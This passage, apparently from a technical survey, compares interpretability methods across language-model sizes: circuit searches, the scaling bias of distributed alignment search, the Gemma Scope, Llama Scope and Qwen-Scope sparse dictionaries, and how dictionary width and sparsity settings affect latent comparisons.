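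Qwen doesn't publish pretraining checkpoints, so Gao and Gao used OLMo 2 to see what order the parts form in. In both the 1B and 7B models, copying a repeated label came first, followed by the tendency to withhold an answer when no label repeats. Matching by class came last in the 7B model, by 630 billion tokens, and never appeared in the 1B model. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B does have readers, so the 1B result doesn't establish a minimum size. The OLMo and Qwen tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the OLMo prompts had four examples instead of twelve, and each point rests on only 30 prompts. Pythia-1.4B stayed at chance throughout, so it couldn't serve as a controlled comparison.

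### A measure that grows with the model

Some differences between sizes come from the measurement method. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in a model's hidden state to carry a concept, such as whether a subject is plural. Researchers copy only the part of the state along that direction from "The key on the cabinet" into "The keys on the cabinet" and check whether the model's answer changes from "are" to "is". They often treat a larger change as better evidence that the direction carries the concept.

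Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with copying the whole state. The answer depends only on the last token's state after the last layer, so copying that state changes the answer exactly as much as replacing the whole sentence would. They call that change the total effect. Copying part of the state should not change the answer more than copying all of it, but copying directions trained with the usual objective did so in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

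They explain the excess with an example in two dimensions. Suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) between the two sentences, and the answer depends on the state through *w* = (1, 1). Copying the whole change moves the answer by *w* · Δ = 1. Copying only the part along a direction *d* moves it by (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ). For the direction halfway between Δ and *w*, about (0.92, 0.38), this is 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. The direction scores higher because it also moves the state along the second dimension, which the change of sentence never touched. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such directions. When a task contrasts just two answers, the largest possible score depends on the angle θ between Δ and *w*:

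largest score / total effect = ½(1 + 1 / cos θ)

The median angle they measured was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

Model size affects this ratio. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared models only within a family, task by task, using three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama. From the smallest size to the largest, the largest possible score grew by a median of 24 to 41 per cent, depending on the family, and DAS scores grew by 16 to 29 per cent. Between Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, the two scores grew by 18 and 9 per cent respectively. Comparing raw DAS scores could mislead someone into concluding that larger models store concepts more cleanly, because part of the increase comes from the method.

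A small change in geometry can produce this. If the ratio rose by 24 per cent from 3.0, the angle would only need to change from about 78 to 81 degrees.

This is the strongest size result of the three studies because the claim is narrow, each task is its own control, and the trend appears in three families, including Pythia, whose sizes share their data. The researchers could also compute a predicted maximum before training any direction, and it grew at every step in all three families, so the growth is not an artifact of training the directions. However, the finding for the smallest step in size depends on the 29 grammar tasks from one benchmark, CausalGym. Meta derived two of the three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B) from larger ones. The cause remains unclear because hidden size, depth and training all vary within each family. The result applies only to the state after the last layer, since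 the team tested just three tasks inside the larger models.

### Searching each size separately

A fair search has to be repeated at each size, because the relevant heads change position. Gao and Gao's readers are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, but in layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The number of heads can change too, so it should also be chosen from data. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this when they studied how Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, finds the letter inside a named shape. They ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to keep, and reported results on 500 new pairs. Copying the outputs of 16 heads redirected the model to another part of the image in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for 16 random heads from the same layers.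 They report that the same types of head appear at every size from 2B to 32B.

Testing heads one at a time can miss a mechanism that a larger model spreads over many heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats on its own. Removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats on new prompts, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. A search that kept only heads above a fixed threshold could have found no brakes in Llama. It helps to test groups of heads at every model size, on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads.

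Circuit comparisons need the same task for every model, and using the same sentences does not guarantee that. Gemma 2's input format includes a beginning-of-sequence token, and without it the 9B model predicted the wrong name on the indirect-object sentences that Tanyel and Ayvaz used. The total effect was about −15 without the token and between 10.7 and 12.9 with it. Comparing models within one family usually keeps the tokenizer and input format the same.

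The values that replace a removed head's output need to be chosen with the same care. Gao and Gao at first took them from prompts that used different labels, and found that this could shift results by up to a nat in either direction. Correcting the error changed one result for Qwen from +0.49 to −0.28 nats. If a team used a different replacement at each model size, or if the same one suited some sizes better than others, the error could look like a trend with model size.

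Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as an effect of size, including which unit they will count and what they will divide by. If a behaviour grows with model size, the relevant figure may be a mechanism's share of that behaviour rather than its absolute effect. Researchers who choose between counting heads and counting key-value sets after seeing the results could make the same model look either concentrated or diffuse.

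Gao and Gao found their circuit in three families but measured its growth with model size only in Qwen3, so the growth could be peculiar to how Qwen made those models. Repeating the four-size search in a family with a different origin would test this. Pythia would be the natural choice, but its 1.4B model couldn't do their task.

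## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope: what the released dictionaries cover

The circuit studies of Qwen, Llama and Pythia searched for heads, one model size at a time. With sparse dictionaries, researchers can instead check whether a small and a large model both have a latent for, say, a name that has already occurred. But each layer of each model needs its own dictionary, and training them takes a lot of compute. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report using over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most researchers therefore rely on published dictionaries and can compare only the model sizes these cover.

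Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. A group based at Fudan University made *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), and Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The table shows what each set provides at every layer. K stands for 1,024, and the residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

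| Release | Models | Sites | Widths | Latents active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16K and 64K (2B), 16K and 128K (9B) | Several levels |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | The same three, plus transcoders | 16K and 256K | 10 or 100 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three, plus transcoders | 32K and 128K | 50 |
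| Qwen-Scope, dense | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | Residual stream | 16 times the hidden size | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, MoE | Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Residual stream | 32K and 128K | 50 (32K) or 100 (128K) |

### One grid across five sizes

The first Gemma Scope is mainly useful for comparing two sizes, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because its 16K-latent dictionaries cover every layer of both. For the 27B, it has dictionaries only for the residual stream after layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46, all with 128K latents. The 2B has a 128K dictionary only at layer 12, so all three sizes share a width only at the middle of the network (layers 12, 20 and 22, counting from 0). Any trend across the three sizes at a shared width rests on that one depth, and it could also arise because the 27B, unlike the smaller models, was not distilled.

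Gemma Scope 2 uses the same dictionary widths, sites and sparsity settings for five model sizes. It has dictionaries at every layer and a finer grid at four layers, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. These are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B model, and 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B. Choosing layers by relative depth matters because layer 17 is two thirds of the way through the 1B model but about a quarter of the way through the 27B. The finer grid adds widths of 64K and, for the residual stream, 1M, with 10, 50 or 150 latents active per token.

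The team also changed how it controls sparsity. Both releases use JumpReLU dictionaries, in which a latent counts as active only when its value exceeds a learned threshold. The first release minimized

reconstruction error + λ · L0

and the team tried several values of λ, so the resulting L0 varies from one dictionary to the next. Gemma Scope 2 instead penalizes the distance from a target *T*:

reconstruction error + λ · (2/*T*) · (L0 − *T*)²

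With a target of 50, a dictionary that averages 60 active latents incurs a penalty of 4λ, and one that averages 50 incurs none. Researchers can therefore target nearly the same L0 at every model size. Matching the dictionary width has limited value, because 16K latents amount to about 26 per hidden dimension in the 270M model and 3 in the 27B.

Some tools in the release describe computation that spans several layers. Each model has a crosscoder for the four chosen layers, and each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones. The team also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input to one MLP and help predict the output of that MLP and every later one. These transcoders make circuits easier to trace because one latent can represent a feature that would otherwise appear separately in many layers.

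The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. Their decoders need a block of weights for every pair of a source layer and a target layer. The 270M model has 18 layers and 171 pairs, while the 27B model has 62 layers and 1,953 pairs, with vectors 8.4 times as long. For the same number of latents per layer, the larger decoder would hold about 96 times as many weights. Comparisons of whole circuits in these dictionaries therefore cover a fourfold range of model size, and the Gemma 3 technical report doesn't cover the 270M model.

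For one combination of width and L0 at the four chosen layers, the release includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds. These are useful for size comparisons because if two dictionaries of the same 1B model share only some of their latents, a researcher can't expect dictionaries of the 1B and 27B models to share more.

### Dictionaries for instruction-tuned models

Every Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has a version for the instruction-tuned model of the same size. The team made these versions by continuing to train the base model's dictionaries on chat data, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models.

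Latent 500 in the instruction-tuned dictionary began as latent 500 in the base dictionary, so researchers can study how it changed without first searching for its counterpart. Latent numbers are unrelated between model sizes, so researchers comparing sizes would have to search for counterparts.

The shared start also weakens some conclusions. If both dictionaries contain a latent for repeated names, post-training may have preserved the feature, or the latent may have stayed near its starting point even though a dictionary trained from scratch would have divided the activations differently. Changes are ambiguous too, because the first stage used pretraining text and the second used chat, so a change could come from the text or the model. Running the base dictionary on the same chats in both models would leave the model as the only difference.

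Other results suggest that base dictionaries carry over fairly well. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B's base dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model's replies. Replacing the tuned model's activations with the base dictionaries' reconstructions harmed next-token prediction almost as little as using dictionaries trained on the tuned model. The base dictionaries did less well when measured by the share of variance they explained. The team guesses that post-training mostly reweights existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Safety researchers may be looking for those chat-specific features, so a small rise in loss is limited reassurance.

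### Llama Scope covers one model

Llama Scope covers one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths (32K and 128K). Researchers can therefore use it to study what a wider dictionary adds at a given layer, but not how the 8B model differs from the 70B.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public cross-layer transcoders for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B among its materials. Llama Scope has no dictionaries of this type, and Llama 3.2 1B is a pruned model, so comparing the two sets would be a poor test of the effect of model size.

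Llama Scope is more useful as a check on results from Gemma or Qwen. He, Shu and colleagues trained it on SlimPajama, a public dataset, whereas the Google and Qwen teams used private text. During training they kept exactly the 50 strongest latents on each token (TopK), then replaced that rule with a threshold that leaves 50 active on average. Performance fell modestly on documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times the training length, with 12 per cent higher reconstruction error and 55 active latents.

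### Dictionaries that grow with the Qwen models

For dense models, the Qwen team made the width proportional to the hidden size, so Qwen3-1.7B has 32K latents per layer, Qwen3-8B has 64K and Qwen3.5-27B has 80K. Google kept the width constant across model sizes, so the expansion factor falls as the models get larger. These choices can bias comparisons in different ways, so a result that holds in both sets is more convincing than one found in only one.

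The seven models offer few sizes to compare within a generation. The set includes two dense sizes of Qwen3 and three sizes of Qwen3.5. The 27B Qwen3.5 dictionaries were trained on the instruction-tuned model and the other Qwen3.5 dictionaries on base models, so an apparent jump between 9B and 27B could come from post-training rather than size.

Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden size of 2,048 and a 32K dictionary with 50 active latents. The second model has about 18 times as many parameters, but the dictionaries have the same shape. Differences between them could therefore come from routing, depth or training, but not from dictionary width or sparsity. Comparing the two dictionaries for a single mixture-of-experts model is less informative, because the wider one also has twice as many active latents.

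The Qwen team discarded activations with extremely large norms, which were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a re-evaluation of released dictionaries, notes that the team does not state the exact threshold. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much the filtering differed between sizes.

Other groups have filled some of the gaps for Qwen3:

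- *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and the training text is public.
- The collection *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, from mwhanna on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has transcoders for 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. The page *Qwen3-4B* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, credits the 4B set to Hanna and Piotrowski and dates it to August 2025. Three of the five names contain "lowl0" and those for 4B and 8B do not, so the sparsity probably differs between sizes.
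- bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* covers the base versions of 0.6B and 1.7B, a fairly well-matched pair.

### Matching latents between a small and a large model

Two studies used the Gemma 2 dictionaries to compare features across sizes. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the latents of two models have a similar arrangement in space. They used 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and proceeded as follows:

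1. Run the same 22,500 tokens of web text through both models.
2. Pair each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several latents share a partner.
4. Compare the directions of the remaining latents with SVCCA, a score that looks for the linear maps that best align two spaces and averages the resulting correlations.

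Layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model, both near the middle, scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the latents were paired at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave a much weaker 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs.

The score covers only the pairs kept in step 3, typically about 20 per cent. The rest may involve features that one model lacks, or the matching may have failed. Rare latents are harder to match, since one that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice in this sample. Distillation could also explain some of the shared geometry.

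Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size, scored only 0.3 at layer 25, compared with the 0.70 above, with 7 per cent of pairs kept. Layer 25 is a late layer, and Lan and colleagues also saw lower scores in late layers of Gemma and Pythia. The two Llama dictionaries differed in width and type. The choice of layer and dictionary may therefore affect such scores more than model size does.

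Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead tried to move a dictionary from a small model to a large one. They fitted two maps, each a matrix plus a constant vector. One converts the small model's activations into the large model's space and the other does the reverse. The transferred dictionary is then

reconstruction of *x* = Up(small model's dictionary(Down(*x*)))

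When a dictionary was transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the share of variance it left unexplained doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the 2B has 2,304 hidden dimensions and the 9B has 3,584, so the transferred dictionary cannot detect anything outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the 9B's space.

The maps also worked better from the larger model to the smaller one. When Chen and colleagues fed the 9B's converted activations into the later layers of the 2B, the loss was 8.3 per cent above the 2B's own. In the other direction, it was 39 per cent above the 9B's. This fits the idea that the larger model represents much of what the smaller one does and more, although a matrix might also miss shared information that the two models encode differently.

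Between Pythia-70M and 160M, starting training from a transferred dictionary cut the computation needed to explain about 90 per cent of the variance by 30 to 50 per cent. But the latents stayed closer to their starting directions than randomly initialized ones did. If a future release used this method, its large and small dictionaries would resemble each other partly because of how the developers trained them, as the base and instruction-tuned dictionaries do in Gemma Scope 2.

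Some comparisons between models don't require matching individual latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how far the sets of active latents overlap when sentences differ in language, script, meaning or wording. It repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 at 1B, 12B and 27B with the same 16K setting and plotted the results by relative depth. The main pattern held at all three sizes, and the ordering also held in Llama Scope. This kind of agreement is easier to establish than agreement between individual latents, but it is weaker evidence that the models share particular features.

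### Are the dictionaries worth using?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Its main evidence was that classifiers built on SAE latents were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which also take far less compute to train. The team kept SAEs as one tool among several and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. In that release, McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour than in inventing new SAE architectures. They also ask other researchers to test SAEs against simple baselines.

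Defenders reply that a probe needs a known concept and labelled examples, while a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In an example from the Qwen team, a Qwen3 model had inserted Chinese text into an English answer. The team ranked the latents by activation, found one for the Chinese language, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. The case shows that the method is convenient, but the problem was visible in the output, so a probe for Chinese would have been an obvious thing to try.

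*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives broader evidence in favour of dictionaries, from matching tasks that included two libraries of formal mathematics, HOL Light and Metamath. Dictionary latents beat the model's raw activations in all 39 combinations of layer, width, sparsity, model size and family. On a 0-to-1 ranking score, the gain was 0.18 to 0.55 on HOL Light and 0.08 to 0.58 on Metamath. The method gives more weight to rare latents, and it did worse in every run without that weighting. However, the paper didn't compare the latents with a trained probe, so its results don't overturn DeepMind's.

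Researchers can train a probe for a known concept at each model size, but they need dictionaries to find features that appear only in the larger model. For that purpose, the latents must reflect the model more than the accidents of dictionary training, and failing to do so is a more serious problem for size comparisons than losing to a probe. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a notable fraction of latents are peculiar to a particular SAE. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* raises a different objection to transcoders, arguing that many of their latents are "neurons in disguise". If that is right, some of the latents in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 transcoders reproduce single neurons, which researchers could compare across sizes without a dictionary.

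## Choosing dictionary width and sparsity when models differ in size

The developers of a published dictionary choose its width and how many latents can be active on a token, and both settings affect which latents training produces. No choice of settings is neutral across model sizes, even keeping them the same. A large model probably represents more things than a small one, so 16,384 latents cover a smaller share of them. A researcher comparing sizes therefore has to test how much a result depends on these settings.

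For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the latents' activations *f*, and the decoder adds up their directions to produce the reconstruction *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is one latent's direction. In both Gemma Scope releases, σ is the JumpReLU threshold. With the first release's penalty, the loss on one token is

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

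where ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of latents active on that token. Activating one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so a higher λ gives a sparser dictionary. Neither this loss nor the target-L0 version that McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2 takes account of the size of the model under study, so developers have to allow for size when they set the width and the L0.

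### What a fixed width does across Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 uses the same dictionary widths for all five sizes of Gemma 3, so the expansion factor falls as the hidden size grows. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists hidden sizes of 640 for the 270M model, 1,152 for the 1B and 2,560 for the 4B, and Google's configuration file for the 27B lists 5,376. The 12B value is an estimate based on the embedding table size in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

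| Model | Hidden size | Expansion at 16K | At 64K | At 256K | At 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 25.6 | 102 | 410 | 1,638 |
| 1B | 1,152 | 14.2 | 57 | 228 | 910 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 102 | 410 |
| 12B | About 3,840 | 4.3 | 17 | 68 | 273 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 12 | 49 | 195 |

The 16K column could mislead a researcher comparing models of different sizes. Suppose every Gemma 3 model has separate directions for repeated names, repeated places and repeated verbs. With 25.6 latents per hidden dimension, the 270M dictionary may have a latent for each. The 27B dictionary has only 3.0 per dimension and probably more features to cover, so training may produce a single latent for "repeated word". The researcher might then conclude that larger models have a more general concept of repetition. If repeated verbs are rare, the 27B dictionary may have no latent for them at all, and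 the feature would seem to disappear as models grow. In both cases the 27B model would still have all three directions, and its 256K or 1M dictionary might have a latent for each.

When a narrow dictionary merges features that tend to occur together, researchers call it hedging. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists hedging among the known ways dictionary settings distort latents.

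### A fixed expansion factor has the opposite bias

*Qwen-Scope* uses 16 latents per hidden dimension for dense models. The same rule would give Gemma 3 10,240 latents at 270M and 86,016 at 27B. That makes merging less likely in the larger model, but it introduces two other problems.

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary breaks into several finer ones in a wider dictionary. If the larger model has the wider dictionary, its features can look more specialized than the smaller model's even if both models represent the same things.

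The other is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for personal names and another for "Mary". If both fire on "Mary", the L0 penalty is 2λ. If the "Mary" latent's direction already includes the name component, that latent alone gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of λ. The name latent then fires on "John" and "Paul" but not on "Mary". A wider dictionary has more specific latents that can do this, so a general latent in the larger model could miss more of its cases. Ablating the name latent would then have a smaller effect in the larger model because of the dictionary.

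Hidden size is also a rough proxy for how much a model represents. The 27B model has 8.4 times the hidden size of the 270M model but about 100 times the parameters.

Even simple statistics depend on the expansion factor. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of latents in GPT-2 small that respond to a single token rose from 0.8 per cent at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48 per cent at 32, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.3. If Gemma 3 followed the same curve, the drop in expansion factor from 25.6 at 270M to 3.0 at 27B would by itself nearly halve the share. The paper also fits a decline in the share with model size, but it uses only three models and calls the fit mainly descriptive.

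Matryoshka training aims to limit splitting and absorption. The developer divides the latents into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used groups containing the first 1/32, 3/32, 7/32 and 15/32 of the latents, and all of them. In a 16K dictionary, the first 512 latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well alone. This favours general features, and later latents can add detail without replacing them. Gemma Scope 2 used a version of this method, but McDougall and colleagues still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question. The method doesn't change the number of latents per hidden dimension.

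The table above lets a researcher apply both width rules to the same release. The 16K dictionary at 270M and the 64K dictionary at 4B both have an expansion factor of exactly 25.6. The 64K dictionary at 1B and the 256K dictionaries at 12B and 27B have factors between 49 and 68. The first Gemma Scope allows a looser match. Gemma Scope's factors range from 4.6 to 36.6, according to the Llama Scope paper by He and colleagues. Its 64K dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a factor of about 28, and its 128K dictionary for 9B has about 37.

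### Choosing widths for equal reconstruction error

A third way to set the width is to make each dictionary wide enough to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured what this takes. They trained dictionaries on OpenAI's GPT-4 with exactly *k* latents active per token, and fitted the error as a function of *k* and the width *n*:

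*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(α + βₖ ln *k* + βₙ ln *n* + γ ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(ζ + η ln *k*)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. *L* is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0.42 means that the dictionary leaves 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. The second term is a floor that extra latents can't remove. The formula gives:

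| Width | Error at *k* = 32 | Error at *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At *k* = 32, the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −0.16, where *n* is the number of latents, so halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. At *k* = 128, halving it takes about 23 times as many. The fit holds only while *k* is small compared with the hidden size, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that size.

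Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. At *k* = 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary of the same width therefore describes a larger model less completely, and no constant multiplier corrects for this, because the right ratio between the widths depends on the target error. For example, if the error above the floor falls with dictionary width *n* as *n*^−0.20 in a small model and *n*^−0.15 in a large one, the large model's dictionary has to grow about 2.5-fold to match the reduction in error from doubling the small model's.

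Dictionaries with equal error can also differ in quality. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across widths, because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could explain nothing yet reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a separate latent for each.

Wider dictionaries also need more training. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed to converge grew as about *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents, so going from 16K to 256K latents takes about six times as many tokens. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that Google trained the first Gemma Scope on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16K, 8 billion from 32K to 524K and 16 billion at 1M. By Gao's *n*^0.65 rule, the 1M dictionaries got about a quarter of the tokens they needed. Differences between narrow and wide dictionaries in that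 release therefore also reflect how well each one was trained.

Ghosh and colleagues show that a low error can hide this problem. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. In BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the strongest activations in each batch, only 2 per cent of latents were recovered at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Researchers who compare individual latents therefore need to match training length as well as error.

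### Rules for L0

Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope each use the same L0 targets at every dense model size. An L0 of 50 is 7.8 per cent of the hidden size in Gemma 3 270M and 0.9 per cent in the 27B. If the 27B represents more things at each token, its dictionary must leave out or combine more of them at the same L0.

Scaling L0 in proportion to hidden size would raise a target of 50 at 270M to 420 at 27B. This assumes that the number of features active on a token also grows with hidden size, which nobody has established. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses dictionaries to assign credit during reinforcement learning, uses an expansion factor of 32 for each model. Its target L0 doubles from 8 for Qwen3-1.7B to 16 for Qwen3-4B, although the hidden size increases by only a quarter.

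L0 divided by width is the firing rate of the average latent. *Learning to Read Out* lists it as "active density" in its dictionary inventory because raw L0 is not comparable across widths. In Qwen-Scope, at an L0 of 50, the average latent fires once in 655 tokens at 1.7B, where the width is 32K, but once in 1,638 tokens at 27B, where it is 80K. Latents in the larger dictionary are rarer by construction, so a finding that larger Qwen models have more specific features might reflect this difference in firing rate. Gemma Scope 2 keeps the firing rate equal across model sizes by fixing width and L0, but its expansion factor falls as models grow.

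#### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most published dictionaries are below it. They first used artificial activations whose true features they knew. One set had five features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so two were active on average. With L0 set to 2, the dictionary recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for four of the features each picked up part of the fifth, which tended to occur with them. When the fifth feature instead tended to occur without the others, those latents picked up a negative part of it.

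In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had 4.88. Training therefore moves the dictionary away from the true features when L0 is too low, and choosing dictionaries by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one. An L0 of 18 also mixed features together, but many latents were still correct, whereas a low L0 affected all of them.

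The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions as a guide. Mixing features within latents makes their directions more alike, and in the artificial data this score was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the score rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks of predicting a known concept from a few latents also peaked near 200.

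The artificial experiments are strong evidence that a low L0 can corrupt latents. The figure of 200 is less certain, because the curves for Gemma were flat over a wide range and the paper recommends the score more for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. The two models have similar hidden sizes (2,304 and 2,048), so the results don't show whether the best L0 grows with model size. If 200 is about right at 2B, every target in Gemma Scope 2 (10 to 150) and Qwen-Scope (50 or 100) is too low. If the best value also rises with size, the larger models' latents would be more mixed, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that large models store concepts less cleanly.

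Other results favour a lower L0. Gao and colleagues found that latents were easier to explain by simple token patterns when fewer were active, but that having more active latents improved the recovery of known concepts. The Gemma Scope 2 model card recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. The best L0 seems to depend on the purpose, which is another reason to compare model sizes at several L0 values.

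#### Matching variance or loss

A researcher could instead choose the L0 for each model size so that explained variance is the same across sizes. This corrects for the larger model's higher error at a fixed L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a dictionary with mixed latents can explain more variance than a correct one.

The alternative is to match the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much the next-token loss rises. This measure gives more weight to the parts of the activation that the model uses. The choice between variance and loss matters in practice because, in Gemma Scope 2, the rise in loss is consistently larger for residual-stream dictionaries than for those on attention or MLP outputs, while the share of variance left unexplained is about the same.

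Many papers scale the loss with a dictionary's reconstruction inserted by reporting the share recovered relative to a model whose activation is set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any dictionary scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer the comparison by compute. In a controlled suite, researchers could also find the smaller model whose ordinary loss equals the larger model's loss with the reconstruction inserted. If Pythia-6.9B with its dictionary inserted predicts no better than Pythia-1B, a comparison of their latents may miss much of what makes the larger model better.

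### Matching latents when the vectors differ in length

Once each model has a dictionary, a researcher has to decide which latents correspond. Within one model, the usual score is the cosine similarity of their directions. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares three ways to use it, with 0.7 as the main threshold:

- one-way matching, which asks whether a latent in dictionary A has any sufficiently similar latent in B;
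- mutual matching, which requires the two latents to be each other's best match;
- greedy one-to-one matching, which pairs the most similar latents first and uses each only once.

A direction in Gemma 3 270M has 640 numbers and one in the 27B has 5,376, so their cosine is undefined. Activations can replace directions, because a latent produces one number per token in any model. The researcher runs both models on the same text and computes, for latent *i* in the small model and latent *j* in the large one,

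ρ(*i*, *j*) = cov(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ) / (sd(*a*ᵢ) · sd(*b*ⱼ))

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the two latents' activations across all tokens. The models have to split the text into the same tokens, which the Gemma 3 sizes do. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single dictionary for several models, keeps the tokens on which either latent is zero, because a token on which only one of them fires is a real disagreement. For comparison, it matches separately trained dictionaries by taking each latent's best partner, with no limit on how often a partner is used. That gives an upper bound on any one-to-one matching, so a low score there means the latents really differ.

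Correlations also need a baseline, because the best of 16,384 candidates can look good by chance. If each latent fires 3 times in 100,000 tokens, about 1.5 of the 16,384 candidates would share a token with a given latent by chance, and one shared token gives a correlation of about 0.33. With 10 firings each, one shared token gives only about 0.1. SharedSAE requires at least 10 firings for this comparison.

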